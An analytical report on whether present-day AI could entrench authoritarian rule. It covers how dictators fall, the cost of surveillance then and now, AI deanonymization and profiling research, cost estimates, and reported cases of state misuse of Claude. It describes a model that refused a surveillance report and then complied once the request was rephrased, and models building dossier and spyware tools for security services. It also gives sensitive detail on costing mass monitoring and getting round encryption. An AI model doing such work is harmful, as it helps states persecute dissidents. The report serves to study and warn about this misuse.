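# Authoritarian entrenchment using present-day AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda

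## What would it mean for AI to entrench an authoritarian government?

An autocracy is a government whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Autocrats hold on to power partly by watching the population, silencing critics and spreading their own account of events, and they have long used machines to help. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives the example of Nazi Germany, which used IBM's technology to organise the logistics of genocide. By 2019, according to Xiao Qiang's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, the Chinese authorities had combined mass video surveillance with facial recognition. They also had programs that identified speakers on phone calls, and data analysis that officials could use to anticipate protests.

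Language models are a later addition to this equipment. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to summarise, translate, sort and write. It processes text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and users usually pay per token. A government that wants to read a million messages can therefore calculate the cost from the number of tokens, whereas the cost once depended on how many clerks it needed.

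The claim is that present-day AI could let rulers watch, silence and persuade people so cheaply that their rule becomes hard to end. "Present-day AI" means the models available by December 2026 and any later models that are no more capable, even if they are used more widely. "Entrenchment" means a lasting fall in the chance that a ruler or regime loses power in any given year.

The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argued in 2020, before chatbots were in general use, that AI makes surveillance cheaper. In a passage that Kling quotes in *1984 finally has arrived*, they wrote that "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages", and that citizens who expect such monitoring change their behaviour before the police need to do anything. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said of newer systems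 in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that AI has made it trivial to build profiles of millions of people from billions of data points, which used to be impractical.

### The two threats every autocrat faces

Whether cheap surveillance would keep a ruler in office depends on what usually removes rulers. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that every dictator faces two threats, an uprising by the population he excludes from power and a challenge from his own circle. Dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they share power with generals, party bosses or leading families. No independent court can hold either side to the bargain, so only his allies' ability to replace him restrains the dictator.

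Svolik's data suggest that it is unusual for mass protest to topple a dictator, although the popular picture of how dictators fall comes from cases like Romania in 1989. Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in the country, and the crowd turned on him. Protest spread, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or a hereditary succession, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them.

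| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" to mean removal by any insider, military or civilian, so the first row includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah by officers in Ghana in 1966.

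A tool that only kept crowds off the streets would thus not reduce the largest danger to a dictator, which comes from his own allies. But he can also use surveillance to monitor those allies. In Svolik's account, allies can check a dictator only while he believes they might rebel successfully, and even a little uncertainty about their chances weakens the threat. A dictator who repeatedly takes power from his allies and survives may become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom they can no longer credibly threaten. Saddam Hussein, Muammar Qaddafi and Joseph Stalin all reached that position. A foreign invasion removed Hussein, an uprising removed Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. If AI made plotting among generals much easier to detect, more rulers might become established autocrats. But the ruler would have to trust whoever ran the monitoring system, and that person would be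 well placed to plot against him.

Control of the public seems to matter more to an authoritarian regime's survival now than the older record suggests. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, ten of them to protests and another 19 through elections. These figures are not directly comparable with Svolik's, because they count regimes and Svolik counted individual leaders.

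### How long regimes last

Entrenching a regime is different from keeping its leader in power. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, succeeded him and the Egyptian regime survived. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics replaced his autocracy with a different one. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, therefore define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. A regime ends when those rules change, whether or not democracy follows.

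Researchers identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military regimes and personalist ones (where one man controls policy and appointments) was eight. In any given year, about 13% of military regimes collapsed, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Individual leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and the regime survived their ouster roughly half the time.

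More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down were immediately followed by another autocratic regime, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. The median unbroken period of undemocratic government, regardless of who was in charge, lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on which of two older datasets one uses.

If a regime faced the same risk of collapse every year, a median life of 14 years would correspond to a yearly risk of just under 5%. Halving that risk would double the median to about 28 years. A yearly risk of 1% would give a median of 69 years, and 0.1% would give almost seven centuries. Real regimes do not face a constant risk, and the calculation leaves out wars and succession crises, but it shows the difference between prolonging a regime and making it nearly permanent. Technology that halved the risk would be a disaster for the people living under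 such regimes, but most of the regimes would still be gone within a lifetime. Near-permanence would require the yearly risk to fall to a small fraction of its usual level and stay there for generations.

Authoritarian regimes have been lasting longer. According to Democracy Digest, Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors put the typical dictatorship's time in power at around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and at nearly 25 years since. This increase began long before language models existed, and it is hard to tell how much technology contributed to it.

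### What control used to cost in people

East Germany is the usual benchmark for how much labour close surveillance once took. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012) reports that in 1989 East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Counting informers, about one East German in 59 worked for the Stasi. Most of the informers watched their neighbours and colleagues. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, 173,000 of them worked for the ministry's counter-intelligence and internal-security units.

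East Germany's Ministry for State Security had to hire more staff to watch more people. Gieseke finds in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook based on personnel records, that the ministry's staff grew by 123% between 1968 and 1982, and the department that tapped telephones by 271%. The ministry demanded exceptional political loyalty from all employees, including kitchen workers, because it feared enemy agents in its own ranks. It also ran its own college to train staff.

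At the East German ratio, China, with 1.4 billion people, would need nearly eight million full-time secret policemen and some 16 million informers. No government is likely to find, vet, train and pay that many reliable people. If software can do even the dullest part of their work, the reading, listening and filing, then large states and poor ones could afford a degree of surveillance that one small state managed at great expense. This is the strongest reason to think that AI might change something basic about autocracy. Sania and her co-authors, who examined six AI systems in use from the United States to China, also single out the dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance.

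### Four steps from capability to permanence

The full claim is really four claims, and each relies on the ones before it.

1. Existing models can do the work of watching, censoring and persuading, at a cost and an error rate that a government would accept.
2. Governments use them for that work.
3. Rulers who do so stay in power longer than they otherwise would have.
4. The result cannot be undone.

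Whether AI can carry out surveillance, censorship and propaganda, whether governments use it that way, whether it prolongs their rule and whether it could make that rule permanent are separate questions that need different evidence. Anyone with access to a model can test what it can do. Learning how governments use it requires leaks, procurement notices and reporting from countries that restrict journalists. To show that this use prolongs a government's rule, researchers have to compare regimes over years and separate the effect of the software from other things that keep a ruler in power, such as oil money, a loyal army or a divided opposition. Nobody can observe permanence, so the case for it relies on history and on reasoning about what might one day end such a regime.

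People often offer evidence for one step as if it settled a later one. A model that can sort messages by political opinion is evidence of capability, but it does not follow that any ministry has bought it or that having it makes a ruler safer. The stakes also differ between steps. A government that uses AI to find and jail dissidents does grave harm even if it falls when it would have without AI. The outcome could be an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, only if all four steps hold.

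### Amodei's four tools

The best-known recent statement of the danger comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on his own website, listed four ways in which AI could help someone seize power or keep it:

- Fully autonomous weapons: swarms of armed drones, possibly millions or billions of them, that could defeat armies abroad and follow individual citizens at home.
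- Surveillance: systems that break into computers, make sense of all the communications they find there, and draw up a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
- Propaganda: personal AI agents that come to know someone over months or years and use the knowledge to shape his opinions.
- Strategic advice: a "virtual Bismarck" that plans diplomacy, military strategy and the use of the other three.

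The list rests on Amodei's argument that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Ceauşescu, for example, fell when his soldiers stopped obeying him. A regime that could hand the work to machines, such as an army of drones, would escape those limits.

Amodei, however, is writing about "powerful AI", which he defines as more capable than the models of the time. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still placed it a year or two ahead. His argument does not necessarily apply to AI that gets no better, and how well it applies differs among the four tools.

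The case that present-day AI could entrench an authoritarian government is weakest for weapons. In February 2026, during a dispute with the US Department of War over what the military could do with Anthropic's models, the company published a *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, in which he wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. In the same statement, he treated mass surveillance as a present concern because AI could already combine scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Propaganda falls between the two. In the essay, Amodei thinks that current models can already have a strong psychological influence on some people, but that anything like brainwashing would require much more powerful ones. Strategic advice is the hardest to judge, because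 a ruler already has human advisers and it is unclear how much longer better advice would keep him in power.

Present-day AI can replace clerks, censors and perhaps propagandists much more easily than it can replace soldiers. A ruler who relies on it still needs people to make arrests and, in extreme cases, to fire on crowds.

### The case that cheaper control changes little

A sceptic can accept that AI makes surveillance cheap and still doubt that it helps autocrats keep power. Sania and her co-authors, though alarmed by their findings, say that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices but extend their reach, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The sceptic would argue that autocrats could already watch the people they most needed to watch, and that those who lost power did so for other reasons.

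It would be hard to argue that the East German regime fell because it had too few informers. The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Yet in the autumn of 1989 hundreds of thousands of citizens took to the streets, and by January the government had to dissolve the Stasi. According to Jedlitschka, the whole collapse took less than four months, after some forty years of nearly unrestrained power. Svolik's table supports a similar conclusion, since most of the dictators in it lost power to men they knew personally and presumably had every reason to watch.

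One reply is that East Germany is a single case of failure, and the years when fear of the Stasi kept people at home left no comparable event for historians to cite. Jedlitschka himself thinks the ministry stabilised the regime for decades by making people unsure who was listening. The other reply is that cheaper surveillance can change the balance between a government and its opponents even if it adds no new capability. A security service that needs a few thousand technicians instead of 91,000 officers is easier to pay in a bad year and has fewer people who might change sides.

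The strength of these replies depends on whether the cost of surveillance was ever what held autocrats back. Cheap surveillance might have saved rulers who fell because they did not notice a movement or plot until it was too large to stop. It would have helped Ceauşescu much less, because he could see the protest in the square below him but had run out of soldiers willing to suppress it.

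## Can current models monitor everyone's communications?

To monitor a whole population, a security service has to collect what people write and say, transcribe speech, identify who is behind each account, pick out the messages that matter, and compile the results into files on individuals. The richest states could already do the collecting before language models existed. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was gathering communications on a vast scale. According to *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), the agency could not analyse so much data in real time, and it struggled to show Congress successes that justified the billions of dollars it had spent. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*, thinks existing language models could do that analysis.

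He is largely right about written messages. Speech is harder to monitor, especially outside the major languages, and no language model can read a message while it is encrypted.

### Getting hold of the data

Telephone tapping used to be selective because someone had to listen to each tapped line. Bulk interception collects a whole population's communications. A government can do this by copying call records, texts and voice traffic from the country's mobile networks. According to Anthropic, a platform built for Mali's state intelligence service does so for about 25 million SIM cards. Public social media posts are even easier to collect because a program can download them.

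Language models contribute little to intercepting communications, which depends on equipment inside the networks and on the government's power over the companies that run them. The models make more difference to how the data is handled afterwards.

### Turning speech into text

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) reports that leading systems often score below 5% on standard English tests. A government monitoring English speakers can therefore replace most of its human transcribers with software.

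Speech recognition has quickly expanded to other languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of freely downloadable models from Meta that cover more than 1,600 languages. In a comparison across 1,570 languages, one of the largest models got no more than one character in ten wrong in 78% of them. But it was that accurate in only 36% of languages with less than ten hours of training recordings.

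People on the telephone interrupt each other, mumble and talk over traffic, which makes them harder to transcribe than someone reading aloud. Awobade and her co-authors tested five systems on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. The best, made by the researchers' own company, averaged a word error rate of 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 32%. The best system's error rate ranged from 7% in Swahili and Kinyarwanda to 39% in Luganda. Police who want to know who is meeting whom need names, but the system did worse on sentences that contained them (23%) than on general conversation (16%).

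Many bilingual speakers switch languages mid-sentence, which causes further transcription errors. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on speech that mixed English with African languages. The best system had an average error rate of 36%, and none got below 24% on any language. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) found that in mixed English and Yoruba speech, nearly all systems had error rates above 97% on the Yoruba words but far lower rates on the English ones.

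These figures can exaggerate how much meaning is lost. Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, tried 37 models on a studio recording of Mali's constitution in Bambara, one of the country's main languages. Even the best model got 47% of the words wrong, but another got only 13% of the characters wrong. Some of the errors were compound words split in two, which a reader would hardly notice. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, report an error rate for Yoruba of 79% on words but 15% on the individual features of its sounds. A transcript of this quality may be good enough to show that a call was about a strike, but probably not to establish when and where the next strike will be.

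A government could do better by training a model on local speech. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 African languages in *WaxalNet* and cut the average word error rate from 52% to 31.5%. The rate fell to 11% for Luganda but was still 69% for Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. Training on related languages did not make up for a lack of recordings in the language itself. A state that intercepts calls has plenty of recordings, but it would first have to pay speakers of the language to transcribe some of them.

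Once communications are in text form, translation is less of an obstacle than when every foreign-language intercept needed a linguist. Anthropic describes an operator in China who knew no Arabic but used its model, Claude, to hold conversations in Syrian dialect over several days.

### Linking accounts to people

Where the law requires identification to buy a SIM card, the government already has a name for most phone numbers. Anonymous accounts on forums and social media are harder to link to a name. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed they could identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix film ratings by matching it to public reviews. But their method needed data in structured tables. Identifying someone from ordinary posts took a skilled investigator hours, so investigators reserved it for important targets.

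Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify people from their online posts, as an investigator would. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and act on what it finds. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

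The same researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, and a program turned the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Stronger models then compared the hundred closest candidates and rated their confidence in the best one. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45% of the matches. A method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1%.

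People become harder to find as the number of accounts grows, but only gradually. When the researchers allowed one in ten of the system's answers to be wrong, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. They project about 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. People who put their LinkedIn address on a forum profile are not trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and the matching test guaranteed that every person had an account in the pool. Their results were much weaker when they split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them using film reviews alone. At 99% accuracy, the system found only 2.8% of the pairs. At 90%, it found 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Dissidents who write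 little and avoid personal details still have some protection, but those who post a lot have much less than they did a few years ago. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports that agents identified 79% of people from very sparse Netflix records, compared with 56% for the original method.

A government can take shortcuts that academics cannot. Ball points out that US federal agencies legally buy commercial data in bulk, and that this data can link an X account to a name and perhaps a home address if the account was used even once to log in to a delivery service.

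### Sorting messages by topic and attitude

Computers have long picked out messages by keyword. A list that contains "protest" will flag someone complaining that a protest blocked the road, and miss an organiser who writes "see you in the square at six". A language model can take the rest of the conversation into account, and an official can change what it flags by editing its plain-language instructions.

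Models can also infer things that people never state. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on her way to work. Drivers make this manoeuvre in Melbourne, so a model can guess where she lives, and it can combine this clue with her other remarks to estimate her age and sex.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to infer eight traits, including income, occupation and place of birth, from the posts of 269 invented people. It got 87% of them right. With 208 real Reddit users, it tested only age and sex, getting age right for 81% and sex for 88%. The age scoring was generous, since a range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and random guessing would get sex right half the time. Newer models would probably do better.

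None of the eight traits was a political opinion, which is what autocrats most want to know and what their subjects have most reason to hide. Security services are trying to infer political opinions anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that had given Claude about 25 social-media posts at a time and asked for each author's political leaning, with a confidence rating. An official cannot tell from such a rating how often the model is right.

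Even sorting by topic can go badly in smaller languages. Awobade and colleagues had Gemini 3 label transcripts with subjects such as health, finance and government, and people checked a sample in six African languages. The model assigned 70% of the labels it should have, but only 42% of the labels it assigned were correct. At that rate, more than half the conversations an agency selected by topic would be the wrong ones.

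### Searching the results and writing a file

A Stasi clerk could look up a name in the ministry's card file, but to find everyone who had complained about food shortages, he would have had to read the reports unless a colleague had indexed the complaint. Embeddings let an official search by meaning, whatever words people used. In one test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and used this kind of search to match the two parts. The right person was among the top 15 of 10,000 candidates for about 80% of queries. The top result was often wrong, so a more expensive model had to read the shortlist.

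Some people have written more than a model can process at once. For this reason, a simple method that gave GPT-4o all of a person's posts together failed on seven of Khan and colleagues' 208 Reddit users, although it was more accurate than their own system on the rest. Their system processes each post once, stores the people, places and habits mentioned in it as a network of linked facts, and searches that network to answer questions. It also provides the posts behind each conclusion, typically about 3% of what the person had written. Human judges found that these posts supported the conclusion in 85% of cases, compared with 33% for posts chosen at random. An officer can use the posts to check a conclusion, and an interrogator can use them to confront someone with it.

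*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that before language models, profiling people from messy text required expertise, and experts considered it too expensive to do on a large scale. Chen and colleagues compared human experts with an automated system on 30 academics who had agreed to take part. The system started with only a name and an employer.

| Investigator | Facts found per person | Share of facts correct | Time per person |
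|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| System using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| System using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |

The researchers estimated the cost at under $3 a person. Academics are unusually easy to profile because universities publish so much about them. The longer files contained six or seven false statements each, while the experts' short ones contained none. A security service might accept such errors even though they would matter to the person profiled. GPT-4o refused the task for 30% of the subjects and Gemini for 3%, but a government could avoid refusals by running its own model.

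### What it would cost

If a country's 25 million phone users each send 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) per message, they produce 37.5 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, processing them all with a model would cost $3,750 a day, or about $1.4 million a year. For 1.4 billion people, it would cost about $77 million a year.

That price is realistic. Since 30 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, has cost $0.20 per million tokens read, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's price list shows half that rate for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and don't need back immediately. IntuitionLabs, which compares AI prices, found rates as low as $0.05 in October 2026.

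But a full system would have to do more than read each message once. A fuller estimate needs further assumptions:

- The model writes a five-token label for each message, at Luna's batch price of $0.60 per million tokens written.
- Calls amount to ten minutes per user per day, and each minute yields 200 tokens of text.
- The government transcribes calls with a compact model like one that Olufemi and colleagues tested, which ran about four times faster than real time on a single processor thread. Renting a thread costs two cents an hour.
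- One message in a hundred gets a closer second reading from GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable OpenAI model with batch prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. It reads 1,000 tokens of surrounding conversation and writes a 100-token assessment.

| Yearly cost | 25 million users | 1.4 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of messages | $1.4 million | $77 million |
| Labels | $1.4 million | $77 million |
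| Transcribing calls | $7.6 million | $430 million |
| First reading of call transcripts | $1.8 million | $100 million |
| Second reading of 1% of messages | $34 million | $1.9 billion |
| Total | $46 million | $2.6 billion |

Reading every message once adds little to the total cost. Most of the money goes on the second reading, so the total depends on how many messages the first reading flags and how good a model the government uses to check them. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, the second reading for 25 million users would cost about $7 million instead of $34 million. If the first reading flagged 5% of messages, using Astra would cost $171 million. Compiling a file on every user at Chen and colleagues' price of $3 each would add $75 million, or $4.2 billion for 1.4 billion people.

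China spends far more than this on public security. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites an estimate from a Taiwanese defence institute that "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, cost China 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) in 2019, more than its official military budget. The $2.6 billion in the table is about 1.3% of that sum, and even ten times as much would be only 13%. For the smaller country, $46 million comes to less than two dollars per user per year, which few governments would find prohibitive.

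The price is also falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year. At the slower rate, the $34 million second reading would cost about $7 million after one year. An earlier analysis by the research group Epoch AI found price drops of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At any of these rates, today's surveillance would become much cheaper within two years, even if models became no more capable.

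### Encryption and the ways round it

The calculation assumes that the government can read the messages. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and receiver can read a message, and even the company that carries it cannot. A mobile operator that copies the traffic gets encrypted data that a language model cannot decipher. In a country where most people use such apps, the system described above could not read most private written conversation.

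Governments have several ways around this. One is to analyse metadata, which records who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Phones that repeatedly connect to the same mast at the same hour suggest a regular meeting, and Mali's platform has functions for inferring secret meetings and flagging anyone who uses encryption. But metadata has gaps. When someone sends a WhatsApp message, the local network can normally detect a connection to WhatsApp's servers but can't identify the recipient.

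Police can also get around encryption by seizing a phone. Encryption protects messages in transit, but an unlocked phone displays them in plain text, including the ones its owner received. Someone who sends 50 messages a day produces about 2.7 million tokens in five years. At the prices above, a cheap model could read them all for 27 cents and GPT-6 Astra for about $14. An officer used to need days to search a phone that thoroughly, so police seldom had reason to do it for a minor suspect.

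Encryption doesn't protect a group chat from a member who is an informer. Anthropic describes an operator in China who extracted conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to profile the people in them. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up convincing histories over months, then join activists' Signal and Telegram groups. This would require much less labour than the Stasi's network of informers.

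The most thorough solution is to move people onto an app that the state can read. In August 2025 the Russian authorities began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and since September the law has required sellers to install Max, a messaging app from the Russian company VK, on new phones and tablets. Max lacks end-to-end encryption, so VK can read what people send and the security services can demand it. The law does not require citizens to use Max, but refusing becomes difficult once their employers and their children's schools have moved to it. China has less need for such a campaign because WeChat, its dominant messaging app, already filters private conversations. Law reports that when one user sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality, it never arrived.

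A national app also deals with the problem of data that foreign companies hold. A government in Minsk or Bamako may be unable to get emails stored on an American server, even if the company that stores them can read them. It can send a legal request, which the company may refuse, or pass a law that requires companies to store data inside the country. It can also block the service, but this risks angering users who previously had no interest in politics.

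### Machines and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit this kind of surveillance, and few security services would want to send their intercepts to an American company anyway. A government would more likely run open-weight models on its own machines, as Mali does with its platform. Anyone can download and use these models without the developer's permission.

If one AI chip running a small model can read 20,000 tokens a second, the first reading would take 22 chips to keep up with messages in a country of 25 million people and about 1,200 in a country of 1.4 billion. The second reading, by a large model that reads 1,000 tokens a second per chip, would take another 145 chips for the smaller country and about 8,100 for the larger. Transcribing the calls of 25 million users would take about 43,000 processor threads, or roughly 340 large servers. By these rough estimates, a poor state could probably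 afford to read everyone's messages once but might have to ration the more careful analysis.

Staffing is a tighter constraint. Law notes that Chinese censorship still relies on human reviewers for ambiguous cases, and a security service has to do more than review. Suppose the second reading passes on only one in a thousand of the messages it examines, and an officer spends an hour on each. The smaller country would have 12,500 cases a day and need about 1,600 officers working eight-hour shifts, not counting those needed to follow suspects or make arrests. A country of 1.4 billion would have 700,000 cases a day, many of them involving harmless people because real opponents are rare, and would need almost 90,000 officers. That is close to the entire staff of the Stasi, for a population 85 times as large as East Germany's.

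## How are governments already using AI for surveillance?

Security services seldom disclose how they use language models, but the companies that sell the models can see what their customers type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account so far, including a chapter on surveillance operations that the company found and shut down between January and July 2026. All of them used its ordinary commercial models rather than its most capable ones, so the operators did not need better AI.

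| Operation | Who probably ran it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| National phone interception in Mali | A consultant to the state intelligence service | The service runs the platform with another model |
| Files on Iranian citizens | Two units tied to paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) | Staff were using at least one of the tools |
| Dossiers on religious leaders, China | One operator at a religious affairs desk | Regular dossiers and daily digests |
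| "Stability maintenance", China | A municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau | Daily reports, and guidance naming ten citizens for "control" |
| Briefings on foreign news, China | A government contractor (medium confidence) | Daily briefings |
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Several days of conversations, no known recruits |
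| Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A commercial surveillance company, or someone acting for it | A pilot |

The operators used Claude to build surveillance software, read data and write reports. Software keeps working after its author loses access to Claude, but reading data and writing reports this way requires daily access to a model.

### Building the software

A Malian consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that intercepts calls and texts on all three of the country's mobile networks. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number to get a dossier on its user. It can also recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, keep watch lists tied to particular areas, and look people up in the national biometric register.

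Malian law requires a court order before the service can obtain some of these records. The part of the platform that writes dossiers originally required a warrant, but the consultant had that requirement removed. The platform also keeps its data indefinitely. Someone on a team of human programmers might have objected or told a journalist. Amodei worries that AI will free rulers from relying on people with consciences. He was thinking mainly of soldiers, but the same applies to engineers, and in this case an existing model could do their work.

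A language model on the service's own computers analyses the dossiers, not Claude, so the platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures, journalists and activists by Malian security services. Anthropic does not report how many dossiers officers have requested, or whether any led to an arrest.

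The two Iranian units had 16 Claude accounts between them. Both worked on a central case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman lists their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab headed "action". One unit, which has seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, had Claude build a web interface for Arman. The other, in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. It built tools to identify the owners of phone numbers and anonymous messaging accounts, a fake web page for stealing national ID details, and a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times calendar but collected the identities of social media users.

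The units shared no code or staff, but both asked Claude to fix the same problems with Arman. AI seems to have helped them much as it helps any office with a clumsy central database and too few programmers. Staff still had to use the tools and decide what belonged under "action", and senior officials gave them some of their assignments. The units also vetted candidates for official posts. This work concerned the regime's own ranks, where Svolik found that most successful threats to dictators originate.

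Other Iranian operators built tools for collecting data. One designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform that read number plates and intercepted phone identifiers, which together could show who was travelling in which car. Another wrote spyware for Windows and lured Iranians with pages about tools for evading censorship. The spyware recorded what they typed while Telegram's desktop app was open. This gets around encryption because it captures messages before the app encrypts them.

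### Reading the data

The larger Iranian unit also had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and obtained a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, or about one in 14,000 of a population of roughly 90 million. This unit's surveillance was still selective, covering about a thousandth as many people as the Stasi's card file, though other Iranian agencies presumably keep their own files.

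The account that gave Claude 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's politics was part of a broader operation. Anthropic traced it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. Its system mapped users' locations and sorted them into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. It also labelled diaspora users as supporters or opponents of the government. The results went into formal Arabic briefings that broke opinion down by Gulf nationality and suggested counter-arguments.

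Anthropic's account of S2T has some independent support. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar product, based on a company brochure that reporters had found in leaked Colombian military files. That product went further, using fake accounts to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and then compromise members' devices. The operation on Claude had prepared more than 255 fake accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used them against real people. If such products reach the market, a government without engineers or analysts could buy a system that sorts its population by political opinion, though the sorting might not be reliable.

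### Writing the reports

In the Chinese cases, Claude did a lot of office work. The operator at the religious affairs desk gave Claude material in several languages, which it used to fill in Chinese templates. The subjects included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some were private citizens. Every template had space for the subject's scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit. The desk also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

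Anthropic writes in its overview of the cases that this unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account of the case doesn't give an earlier headcount or explain what happened to the analysts, so it doesn't confirm the reduction, which would be the best evidence yet that AI replaces intelligence staff. It does show one operator running four streams of work that would normally occupy a team. It is unknown whether the dossiers were accurate or whether anybody read thousands of them a month.

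The three "stability maintenance" accounts used different degrees of automation. The police academy student worked by hand. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for him, then complied when he rephrased the request. The resulting guidance named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring, a summons to a coercive interview, or interception before they could petition. Petitioning is a legal way to complain to higher officials in China, and local officials often try to stop it because complaints reflect badly on them. It is not known whether the police acted on the guidance.

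The cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to extract posts through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors a daily report on sensitive incidents. The accounts it followed included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China. The state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents in the government's own format. It also wrote a manual for colleagues that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

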